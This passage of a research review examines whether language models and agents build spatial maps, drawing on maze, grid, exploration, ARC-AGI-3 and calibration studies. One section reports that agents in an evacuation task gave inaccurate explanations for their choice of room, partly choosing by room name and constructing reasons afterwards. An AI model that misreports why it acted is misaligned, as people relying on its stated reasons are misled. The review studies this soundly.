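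The benchmark can't separate the effect of a language's script from the effect of its preferred way of giving locations, because the two nearly coincide in this sample. English, Spanish and German share both, as do Chinese, Japanese and Korean in the benchmark's classification. The differences between languages also appear at level 0, where a model only has to recall a fact. The average there was 50 per cent for the three European languages and 29 per cent for Arabic. A shortage of Arabic and Thai training text is a simpler explanation than a difference in spatial thinking. Some of the gaps may not reflect language ability either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61 per cent for updating the scene in English and 4 per cent in German, a language it handles well in other tasks.

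### Later models

More recent results show that models can overcome the obstacles of viewpoint and bookkeeping in text. In Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a model reads about a square board with a few particles on it, followed by 10 to 200 moves and rotations. Each particle moves relative to its own heading, and when the board turns, everything on it turns too. The model then has to give the position or heading of something, in absolute terms or relative to something else.

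GPT-5.4 got 99 per cent of the 330 questions right. Earlier scores included 74 per cent for GPT-5, 45 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 15 per cent for GPT-4.1. The version of GPT-5 used for ordinary chat also got only 15 per cent, so much of the improvement probably comes from long reasoning. GPT-5.4 made at most a handful of errors, so it must have answered nearly all of the relative questions correctly. This is evidence against the idea that text itself prevents a change of viewpoint.

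The task is well suited to written reasoning, though. The description gives every starting position, so the model can do path integration in writing, recording each particle's position and heading and updating them after every action. The model doesn't have to infer an unknown layout from scattered remarks.

Keeping track of a whole scene is much harder. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a grid of about 250 cells, a set of rules and up to 64 events, such as reflecting a region or sliding objects until they hit an obstacle. The models had to write out the final grid without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got the entire grid right 95 per cent of the time after one event and 13 per cent of the time after 64.

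A fall like this can come from rare errors, since a model that handles each event correctly 97 per cent of the time would get all 64 right only 14 per cent of the time (0.97⁶⁴ ≈ 0.14). Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids after 16 events had at most five wrong cells. Every model also sometimes got a longer series right but failed, in a separate request, on a shorter part of it. These results look more like occasional errors in calculation than a fixed misunderstanding of the rules.

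*PlanarBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn a network of links into a drawing on a flat surface, a step that the maze lists don't require. Gemini 3 Pro scored 151 out of 199 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 144. Extended reasoning raised the score of Moonshot's K2 from 25 to 78, but GPT-5 scored about 124 with or without the highest reasoning setting. Averaged over all the models tested, more than 98 per cent of attempts at networks with 11 or 12 links failed.

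Researchers have mostly tested the newest models on tasks that add images or exploration. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 93 per cent of the interactive 3D tasks in *SpaceAct* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra completed 86 per cent of the tasks in *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which are set in Minecraft copies of real places. *MindTopo* (2026) tests properties such as enclosure and order. Even on its easy reasoning questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 76 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people.

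Models from the first half of 2026 still depended on notation. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports results for three such models on picture mazes that came with a text description. They solved 27 of 45 when they moved by turning left or right and stepping forward, but only 12 when they had to use compass directions. Without the text description, they solved 5. No one seems to have repeated the comparison between lists and drawings on the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap Li and colleagues found may have narrowed or closed.

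### A map or a fresh calculation?

GPT-5.4's near-perfect score leaves open whether a model that reasons at length has a map or works out each answer from the description. If the model's written reasoning contains coordinates for every place and the model uses them to answer later questions, then it has a map in that text, regardless of what its activations contain.

Much of the reasoning in these experiments is link-by-link search. Gemini solved the mazes by following links outwards from the start until it reached the goal, then repeated the search for the next question. This requires only the links, so a correct answer is evidence of a reliable procedure but little evidence of an internal map.

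Mistakes could help show whether a model answers from one layout or calculates each answer afresh. Suppose it reads a long description of a town and puts the library on the wrong side of the river. If it uses one layout, every answer that involves the library should be wrong in the same way, just as people's errors in the wormhole maze all pointed to the same wrong place. If it calculates each answer afresh, its mistakes should be scattered and sometimes contradict each other. DeepSeek's changed answers to the same question fit the second pattern better. Researchers could run this test on any chatbot, ideally with each question in a separate conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answers.

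*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models answer questions about a described layout with how well they draw it. The prompts describe up to eight objects with statements such as "the lamp is to the upper left of the box", and the model either answers a question about two of the objects or draws all of them on a grid of characters. GPT-OSS-20B answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly but scored 44 per cent for its drawings.

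The drawing score may not rule out that the model read its answers off a complete layout. The paper describes the score both as the share of each description that the drawing reflects and as the share of drawings that are accurate. If it is the share of accurate drawings, it needs no special explanation, because a model that places each of twelve relations correctly 93 per cent of the time would get all twelve right in only about 42 per cent of drawings.

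Making the models draw a map first lowered their accuracy, because errors in the map led to wrong answers. GPT-4.1 fell from 86 to 84 per cent and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 75 to 67. When Huang and colleagues supplied a correct map along with the description, the two models reached 93 and 84 per cent.

Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model on 4,000 examples of turning descriptions into drawings. Its accuracy on questions about descriptions rose from 75 to 82 per cent, although it no longer had to draw anything to answer them. Training it to turn drawings into descriptions left its accuracy at 74 per cent, so the gain did not come merely from seeing more text of this kind. Training it to draw also improved its results on three other spatial benchmarks that contain no drawings.

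The model may have learned to lay out the objects internally as it reads, or only to combine directions more carefully, which placing objects on a grid would also teach. Probing the activations for the objects' positions before and after training could help distinguish these possibilities.

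## Agents that explore and record what they find

A model that reads a description of a maze gets all the information at once, in an order someone else has chosen, but a person exploring an unfamiliar building has to choose where to look and fit each view together with earlier ones. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in AI agents, which are models that act in an environment step by step and see the result of each action. At every step, the agent is also asked to write out its current map. This version of the readable-layout test works even on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't record.

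### Exploring three rooms

Each scene has three connected rooms, each a six-by-six grid containing four objects. Every object faces north, south, east or west. The agent starts at a random spot, given only the number of rooms and the names of the objects. It can turn, look at what is within a 90-degree field of view, or go to an object it can see. It can stop at any time, up to a limit of 20 steps. It then answers nine kinds of question, such as which direction one object is from another, or what the room looks like from a given object's position.

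Zhang and colleagues built every layout in two versions. When a model looks in the text version, it receives phrases such as "chair is front-left and near", where "near" means no more than two squares away. In the image version, it receives a picture of the same scene from a 3D simulator. To separate exploring from understanding, they also gave the models records of simple programs exploring the layouts and asked the same questions. The table gives the average scores of three leading models from late 2025.

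| Version | Who explored | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Program | 90.4% | 86.5% | 73.6% |
| Text | Model | 72.0% | 81.5% | 65.9% |
| Images | Program | 57.1% | 60.5% | 43.1% |
| Images | Model | 46.0% | 57.3% | 29.6% |

Three people who explored five scenes of each version scored 87 per cent with text and 96 per cent with images. The models, by contrast, did much worse with images than with text.

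The two text rows exaggerate how much the models lose by exploring for themselves. The program in that version kept looking until its observations determined every position, while the models often stopped with some positions still uncertain. A simpler program that took only about nine steps is a fairer comparison. Given that program's records, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9 per cent and Gemini 86.7, so GPT-5.2 lost about 12 points by exploring for itself and Gemini about 5, although both took more steps than the program. GPT-5.2 tended to go straight to each new door and leave the current room half explored. Gemini more often turned to scan a room before moving on.

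### The maps that agents wrote

When asked for its map, the agent wrote two lists. One gave the coordinates and facing direction of every object seen so far, measured from the agent's starting point. The other covered only the objects now in view, measured from where the agent stood. Zhang and colleagues scored the positions in a list as

position score = (K/N) × e^(−error/size)

where K is the number of objects listed and N the number that exist. The error is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between listed and true positions, and the size is the typical distance of the objects from the map's origin. If the agent lists every object and its typical error is a fifth of the size, the score is e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent. Overall correctness is the average of this score, the share of correct directions between pairs of objects, and the share of correct facing directions.

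| Score (per cent) | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final map, overall | 80.0 | 81.4 | 32.2 | 52.1 |
| Final map, positions | 75.1 | 75.5 | 42.0 | 62.5 |
| Final map, facing | 91.0 | 92.5 | 20.2 | 32.2 |
| Newly seen objects, positions | 86.8 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| Newly seen objects, facing | 100 | 99.9 | 33.5 | 43.8 |
| Stability of positions | 67.6 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
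| Agreement between the two lists, positions | 86.0 | 84.8 | 58.7 | 68.3 |

If the agent listed all the objects, a position score of 75 would mean a typical error of about 29 per cent of the map's size, and GPT-5.2's score of 42 from images would mean about 87 per cent. Missing objects also lower the score, so the true errors may be smaller. So with text, both models could write out a rough but usable map of rooms they had just explored. With images, GPT-5.2 gave the right facing direction less often than random guessing among the four options would.

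Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents' maps are unstable and that new updates overwrite correct information. They count an object as stable if its listed position is at least as accurate as it was at the previous step. This is a harsh measure, because shifting a chair slightly the wrong way on the map counts the same as putting it in another room. In the text version, a word such as "near" covers a range of distances, so an agent that keeps adjusting its estimates will sometimes make one a little worse. That probably explains why stability was only 68 per cent with text even though the final maps were fairly good.

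The image results for GPT-5.2 fit their conclusion better, since its position score fell from 72 for newly seen objects to 42 in the final map. But the final score also counts objects that GPT-5.2 never found because it stopped too early. Gemini's score fell only from 68.5 to 62.5, so overwriting could explain only a small decline.

It is harder to judge from these maps whether the agents have one consistent layout. A list of coordinates gives each object exactly one position, so the distances between objects always fit on a flat surface, just as drawing on paper forced people's plans of the wormhole maze to be consistent. Comparing the two lists is more informative, because an agent could put the lamp left of the sofa in one and right of it in the other. With text, the lists mostly agreed, but with images they often didn't. An even better test would be to collect the agent's separate answers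 about directions and check whether any single layout could produce them all.

### Revising the map

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues secretly moved or turned four objects after the agent finished exploring. The agent kept its record of the first visit and had to explore again to find out what had changed. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored about 98 per cent or more on a measure that penalises missed changes and false reports. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68 per cent for moved objects and 14 per cent for turned ones, and Gemini scored 83 and 24 per cent. GPT-5.2 also kept exploring for about six steps after seeing the last changed object.

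The models' new maps sometimes kept the old information, which Zhang and colleagues call belief inertia. To measure this for objects that had been turned, they checked whether the agent still gave the old direction. GPT-5.2 did so 69 per cent of the time with images and 6 per cent with text, while Gemini did so 51 per cent of the time with images and 8 per cent with text.

For a moved object, the researchers checked whether the agent's remaining error pointed back towards the old position. Suppose a lamp moves from (2, 2) to (6, 2). An agent that lists it at (4, 2) errs towards the old position, while one that lists it at (8, 2) errs by the same amount in the opposite direction. If errors were unrelated to the old positions, the score would average about zero. The measure also gives more weight to estimates that stay close to the old position. With a maximum score of 100, GPT-5.2 scored 35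 with images and 13 with text, and Gemini scored 14 and 6.

Poor vision may explain much of this. With images, the models gave the right facing direction for only 34 to 44 per cent of the objects they saw for the first time. A second look at a chair therefore gave them little usable evidence that it had turned, so it was natural to repeat the old answer. The revised positions of the changed objects were also about as accurate as positions in the first map (42.9 per cent against 42.0 for GPT-5.2, and 63.1 against 62.5 for Gemini). If the models had often kept the old positions, the revised scores should have been lower.

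With text, these agents could clearly update a spatial record. But the experiment demands less of them than Hsiao's maze demanded of the rats, which had to choose a different route as soon as they met the block. An agent that only has to report changes can find some by comparing what it sees with what it saw earlier from the same spot.

### Is the written map the one the agent uses?

When Zhang and colleagues gave the two models the true map before the questions, scores rose to about 95 per cent in both versions. The models can therefore use a map in this format, and most of their errors come from failing to build a correct one. But when the models had to write their own map before answering, they did slightly worse than when they answered directly. Huang and colleagues found the same when they made models draw a layout first.

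The accuracy of an agent's map also correlated only moderately with the accuracy of its answers, at 0.42 and 0.47 with text and 0.57 and 0.65 with images. Squaring these correlations shows that map accuracy accounts for about 18% to 42% of the variation in answer accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the model has an internal map and loses detail when writing it down. But as with the text mazes, the model may store no map and instead calculate the written map and the answer separately from the record of its exploration, which is still in its context. The two would still tend to be right or wrong together, because exploring a scene badly would make both less accurate.

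One way to distinguish these explanations would be to give the model its exploration record and a map that shows one object in the wrong place. If its answers about that object matched the map rather than the record, the model would be relying on the map. A correct map can't distinguish the explanations because it agrees with the record.

In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) altered part of an agent's written record. They tested eleven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in 16 simulated buildings with four to six rooms. An evacuation alarm has gone off, and the agent has to explore the building, map it and name the safest room for people to gather in. In one condition, a program stores the map that the agent dictates and shows it to the agent at every step. In the other, the agent has only its conversation history, including the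 images. Every ten steps, the experimenters copy the conversation and prompt the model for the full map in the copy. They then discard the copy, so the agent can't use the text of that map in later steps.

La Malfa and colleagues tested seven models with published weights both with and without the stored map. With it, the models' final maps included 56 per cent of the objects they had seen, compared with 29 per cent without it. About half of the loss came from objects the models never wrote down correctly, and the rest from objects that appeared in an earlier map and then disappeared. Claude Sonnet 5.5's share also fell without the stored map, from 77 to 43 per cent, while Gemini 4 Argon's stayed at about 90. An agent may have left an object off its map without forgetting it, because the image was still in its context. When Claude wrote a map from memory, 92 per cent of its entries were right,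 so it may have been listing only the objects it was sure of or thought important.

The stored map also made Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol more likely to stop exploring before they had visited every room. They did so in 74 per cent of runs with the map, compared with 21 and 10 per cent without it. La Malfa and colleagues switched off reasoning in both models to save money, so these results don't show the models at their best.

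The agents often explained their choice of room inaccurately. When they had the stored map, 23 to 40 per cent of their checkable factual claims were wrong, depending on the model. Gemini 4 Argon made the best maps but had the highest share of wrong claims, so it either did not consult its map when it wrote the explanation or read it badly.

La Malfa and colleagues tested what the choice depended on by repeating the final step with two room names swapped. If the agent had chosen the office, for example, the office might now be called the kitchen and the kitchen the office. They also swapped the names in the agent's recent reasoning, but left the objects, doors and image unchanged. Models with published weights switched to the room that now had the chosen room's old name in 33 per cent of runs, compared with 9 per cent when the prompt was unchanged. For the three commercial models, the figures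 were 22 and 5 per cent. The effect was statistically significant for seven of the eleven models.

An agent may therefore record that a room contains a stove and still choose the room because of its name. We would expect this if models partly construct their reasons after choosing, although some of the false claims may be mistakes about what was in the room. The map did affect the choice to some extent. When every room had the same uninformative label, the models still made their original choice in 65 to 73 per cent of runs, not far below the 75 to 77 per cent when the prompt was unchanged.

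Training can make a written map more useful. Zhang and colleagues cite MindCube, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues (2025) on scenes shown from a few viewpoints, where models reasoned better after learning to predict the layout first. This is compatible with the slight loss in Theory of Space, where the models had no such training, because an untrained model's map may contain more errors than the calculation it replaces. The benefit doesn't mean that the model had the same map before it started to draw.

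### Notes on unfamiliar games

Agents have become much better at keeping their own records since Theory of Space. The clearest results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from the ARC Prize Foundation. In each game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but isn't told what the objects are, how they behave or what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with a human baseline, and an agent gets 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

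ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for two setups. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward notes that it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The other setup, the provider adapter, also kept the model's hidden reasoning state between actions and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. With the adapter, Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent, and in one series of runs it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

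Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's position, what it is carrying and its heading. Others list the coordinates of the controls or the order in which to lengthen and shorten a mechanism's arms. The positions and headings are allocentric, since they refer to the board and compass directions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, accepted the notes as explicit symbolic world models and said that the key unknown is how robust this ability is.

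The games test map-making less directly than Theory of Space does. Each frame shows a whole grid, so the agent seldom has to piece a layout together from partial views. It receives the grid as text, so it needs no vision. The agent mostly has to remember things the current frame doesn't show, such as what a control does, which ideas have failed and what it planned to do next.

### What the gap between the setups means

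The two scores might suggest that more than a third of Astra's map was in its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) could be read as supporting this kind of inference. It describes July results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the standard setup discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief accompanying notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves.

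As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large gap for Astra as well.

The scores don't separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of a better history, because both changes happened together. ARC Prize's results for Astra at different reasoning settings complicate this further.

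| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap was 61 points even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little or no hidden reasoning to keep. Much of the adapter's advantage may therefore come from how it preserves the conversation, including the summaries it makes. Those summaries could contain a map, or just enough of the history for Astra to work out the layout again.

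In the standard setup, Astra also did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. The setup kept Astra's visible notes but threw away its private reasoning. With a little private reasoning, Astra may have done some of its working there instead of in the notes, and so lost it. Comparing the notes from the two settings would test this explanation.

The scores establish that the visible notes left out something Astra needed, but it could equally have been a position, a rule of the game or a half-finished plan. Altering the notes would be more informative. A researcher could change "facing west" to "facing east" in a game where the frame doesn't show the heading, then check whether Astra's next move changes to match.

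In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup and 100 per cent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The gap between the best scores in the two setups shrank from about 37 points to 30. The earlier model had already reached the ceiling in the adapted setup, so nearly all of the change came from the standard one. Either the new model writes more complete notes or it can reconstruct more from the notes it has.

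### Maps written as programs

An agent that can run code may store what it learns as a program. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a sandbox for running code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added others for combat and for patrols that move. It used another script to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

In July 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, described an agent whose basic method is to write the rules of the game as a program. The model decides what the objects are, writes the program, tests it against the moves made so far and uses it to plan its next moves. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games, compared with 13 per cent in the standard setup, and a combination of two Claude models scored 99 per cent.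 These scores are somewhat inflated because the agent got a second run, with a stronger model or setting, on any game where it scored below 80, and the better result counted.

It is much easier to show that a program of this kind affects what the agent does than to show the same for a map written on request. The agent runs the program to search for a plan, so if the program has a wall in the wrong place, the plan should fail in the real game. The agent can then tell from the failure that the program needs correcting. In Theory of Space, by contrast, an agent could write a bad map and never have to rely on it.

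*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that relies even more on its own files. It runs on a compressed open model and tests ideas about a game with short series of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain when its context fills up and a new one begins. The test games don't update the agent's weights, so in a new context the files are its only record of earlier discoveries. The agent scored 75.6 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this to many design and training choices together, and the score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

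An agent can use files that record where everything is as a cognitive map, whatever the model's activations contain. It can use coordinates in its written reasoning the same way.

### Seeing and mapping

An agent that puts the sofa in the wrong room may have failed to recognise it, or may have seen it correctly and then lost track of where it was. Theory of Space separates these failures fairly well because its text and image versions use the same layouts. When a program did the exploring, GPT-5.2 scored 33 points lower with images than with text, and Gemini scored 26 points lower. With text, they still got 10 to 14 per cent of the questions wrong, and vision can't explain those errors. However, the text also names the objects and sorts distances and directions into categories for the agent, so the two versions differ in more than vision.

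Questions about a single picture are a useful check because many of them require no map. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one trial model got wrong. The five best of 18 newer models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all the models' wrong answers.

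The benchmark's vision category contains 204 questions, or 37.5 per cent of the total, on skills such as counting, recognising colours and reading charts. Spatial questions are in a separate category. If the 73 per cent refers to the vision category, the models were wrong about four and a half times as often on vision questions as on the others. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. That makes sense, because a model can recheck a calculation by writing it out, but writing won't correct a miscount of objects in an image.

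Models are more likely to make mistakes on harder pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models answered only 65.6 per cent of them correctly within three tries. An agent that makes such mistakes while exploring will record them on its map, however well it combines its views.

In La Malfa and colleagues' experiments with darkness, a failure of vision could easily be mistaken for a failure of mapping. Strong darkness reduced the share of objects that came clearly into view by only 7 percentage points for the models with published weights and 12 for the commercial ones. The share of those objects that appeared correctly on the map fell by 28 and 31 points. Most of this second loss was probably in recognition. An object counted as seen if it covered at least 200 pixels with enough contrast, whether or not the model recognised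 it. Dense smoke, by contrast, cut the share of objects that came into view by 25 to 39 points.

The best models can now map what they see fairly well in good light. Gemini 4 Argon entered 98 per cent of the rooms, and with the stored map it recorded 90 per cent of the objects it saw, each in the right room. The task is easier than Theory of Space in one respect, because the agent receives its own coordinates and heading at every step. An entry also needs only the right type of object and the right room, so an agent can score well without recording each object's position accurately.

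Blueprint-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, removes even that help. According to Epoch AI, an agent looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws a floor plan showing the rooms, their connections and their relative sizes. The agent isn't told where the camera stood, so it has to recognise the same doorway or window from different sides. The test covers 50 apartments, and the agent can keep a notepad from one to the next. Random plans score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. People scored about 0.59 on some of the apartments.

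The scoring is more lenient about layout than the task suggests. It treats each plan as a network of rooms and compares the connections, the numbers of rooms and doors, and some related properties, including orientation. A plan that is rotated or mirrored gets the same score. Suppose a hall has a kitchen on its left and a bedroom on its right. A plan that swaps them would send a visitor through the wrong door, but it would lose no points because the network is the same. A high score would therefore be good evidence of a cognitive graph and weaker evidence of a map. Researchers could find out how much of a low score is due to vision by giving the same agent a written description of each photograph and comparing the two plans.

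## Confidence in wrong spatial answers

An agent that puts the sofa in the wrong room on its map does less harm if it marks that entry as doubtful, because someone can then check it. If it gives every entry the same confidence, a reader can't tell which ones are likely to be wrong. Researchers have studied whether models have maps much more than whether they can flag doubtful entries, and most work on the second question uses pictures.

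### Three ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 1 after each answer. This works with any chatbot, but the rating is itself generated text and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of two sizes of vision-language model depended little on their own written reasoning, and least of all on the visual part of it. The ratings are also coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91 per cent of the ratings from chat models that don't reason before answering were multiples of 5 per cent, as were 61 per cent of those from reasoning models.

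Another method uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. If the model has to answer "yes" or "no", the probability of the word it picks can serve as a measure of its confidence. Longer answers are harder to score. When a model writes "to the left of the person", for example, the probability of "to" is almost no help in judging how close the model came to writing "right".

The remaining method is to ask the same question repeatedly, perhaps in different words. If eight out of ten answers put the library north of the station, the confidence is 80 per cent. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain.

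Some studies use a cruder signal and let the model choose "not sure". Others ask for a position together with a margin of error.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions about directions in a town and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | −15 points |
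| 70% | 4 | 1 | 25% | −45 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | +10 points |

Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the share of right answers:

overconfidence = (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.4)/10 − 5/10 = 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy at each level separately. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculate

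ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

In this example, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. This is higher than the overconfidence of 0.22 because ECE uses absolute values, so the model's underconfidence at the 40 per cent level doesn't offset its overconfidence at other levels. For the same reason, ECE can never be smaller than the overconfidence on the same answers.

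Neither number measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation in terms of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 of them and 7 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5)/25 = 0.66.

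A model can do well on one property and badly on the other. If this model's confidence rating had been 50 per cent every time, its overconfidence and ECE would both be 0, but the ratings would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Subtracting 22 points from each of its actual ratings would remove the overconfidence but leave AUROC at 0.66, because the order of the ratings wouldn't change. A user who knows that a model is generally overconfident can correct for it, but no such correction will help if the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

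### Stated confidence on spatial questions

There is very little direct evidence. Searches of the 2026 literature found no study that asked the leading models how sure they were of their answers about text mazes, directions or distances, although one may exist. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports confidence on questions unrelated to space, including 167 wrong answers that models from six labs gave with a numerical confidence. The models rated their confidence at 80 or more out of 100 for about 72 per cent of these answers, and below 50 for 9 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers, right or wrong, between 90 and 100. These figures don't show whether models are as confident in their wrong spatial answers.

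Hiremath and Hiremath gave 47 trick questions in 21 categories, including a spatial category, to two models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with four different amounts of reasoning and Llama-3.3-70B without reasoning, and counted the wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. The spatial category had the third most, after counting and set theory.

This evidence is suggestive at most. There were only about two questions per category, and the smaller model was asked each one up to twelve times, so a single hard question could have put its category near the top. The paper prints only one spatial error, in which the model answered 27 instead of 512, and the question looks more like a puzzle about counting cubes than one about a layout. Only 42 per cent of all responses were usable. The rest included refusals and hedged answers, and leaving those out probably made the models look more confident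 than they were.

The calibration figures also can't all be right. For the 8B model without reasoning, the paper reports an overconfidence of 0.49 and an ECE of 0.044, but on the same answers the ECE would have to be at least 0.49. All the other rows of the results have the same problem. If the accuracy and overconfidence figures are the correct ones, the 8B model's average confidence was about 95 per cent without reasoning and 98 per cent with the most reasoning, while its accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent. Overconfidence therefore fell by half because the model got more questions right.

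### Larger models and "not sure"

Most of the other evidence comes from questions about pictures. *CausalSpatial* (2026) shows a model a scene and asks what would happen if something moved, for example whether a car driving forward would hit a vase. The multiple-choice options include "not sure". On computer-generated scenes, people answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, answered 54 per cent correctly.

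On a smaller set of real photographs, larger Qwen3-VL models answered "not sure" less often. The 4-billion-parameter model gave that answer 20.7 per cent of the time. The strongest model, with 30 billion parameters and written reasoning, never gave it, even though it got nearly a third of the questions wrong. Its accuracy was about 25 points below the 93.1 per cent that people achieved.

The two models at the ends of that comparison differ in reasoning as well as in size. The results for the harder computer-generated questions, where the moving object can affect several others, help separate the effects of reasoning and size. The last column of the table shows what remains after subtracting the right and "not sure" answers.

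| Model | Right | Not sure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.1% | 10.4% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.9% | 7.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 29.7% | 1.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 41.3% | 1.1% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, reasoning | 44.8% | 0.4% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44.2% | 17.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 1.1% | 44.4% |

Larger models chose "not sure" less often, and so did models that used reasoning. A model that knows more should choose it less, and guessing can't lower a model's score because "not sure" is scored as a wrong answer. But the 30B model without reasoning was right only about 1 percentage point more often than the 4B model and wrong 8 points more often, so mistakes replaced most of the "not sure" answers. Reasoning made the 8B model less accurate and less likely to answer "not sure".

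The trend has exceptions. The smallest model in the family, with 2 billion parameters, chose "not sure" only 1.8 per cent of the time on these questions, although it was right on 29 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often chose "not sure", so it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 despite getting fewer right. When they did answer, the two models were right about equally often (53 and 55 per cent).

### When the picture hides the answer

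Every CausalSpatial question has an answer, so "not sure" is never correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, which included questions whose correct answer is "cannot determine". They generated 240 indoor scenes and placed something large, such as a cabinet, between the camera and the object in the question. When less than 5 per cent of that object was visible, they counted its position, distance and size relative to other things as impossible to determine.

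| Model | Right when the answer was visible | Chose "cannot determine" when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Random choice | 32.3% | 23.3% |

GPT-5.4 recognised hidden evidence at a rate slightly below chance. GPT-4o recognised it most often but had the lowest accuracy of the eight models on answerable questions, which suggests that it was cautious in general. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to doing both well. The models usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the object was hidden, so their failures on the next question often came from not using that information.

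Perspective caused a different kind of error. The experimenters moved the camera close to one of two similar objects, such as chairs, so that the picture misrepresented their relative sizes. GPT-5.4 gave the answer the picture wrongly suggested 61 per cent of the time, gave the correct answer 16 per cent of the time and abstained 17 per cent of the time. When shown five other views and asked which would help most, it chose the right one 71 per cent of the time. But when it first had to decide whether it needed another view, it succeeded only 28.5 per cent of the time, counting correct answers from the first picture as successes.

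GPT-5.4's problem was that it seldom recognised that it needed a better view, though it was reasonably good at choosing one. If it had picked the right view after abstaining as often as it did when asked outright, it would have succeeded in 15.6 + 0.71 × 16.7, or about 27 per cent of cases, which is close to its actual score.
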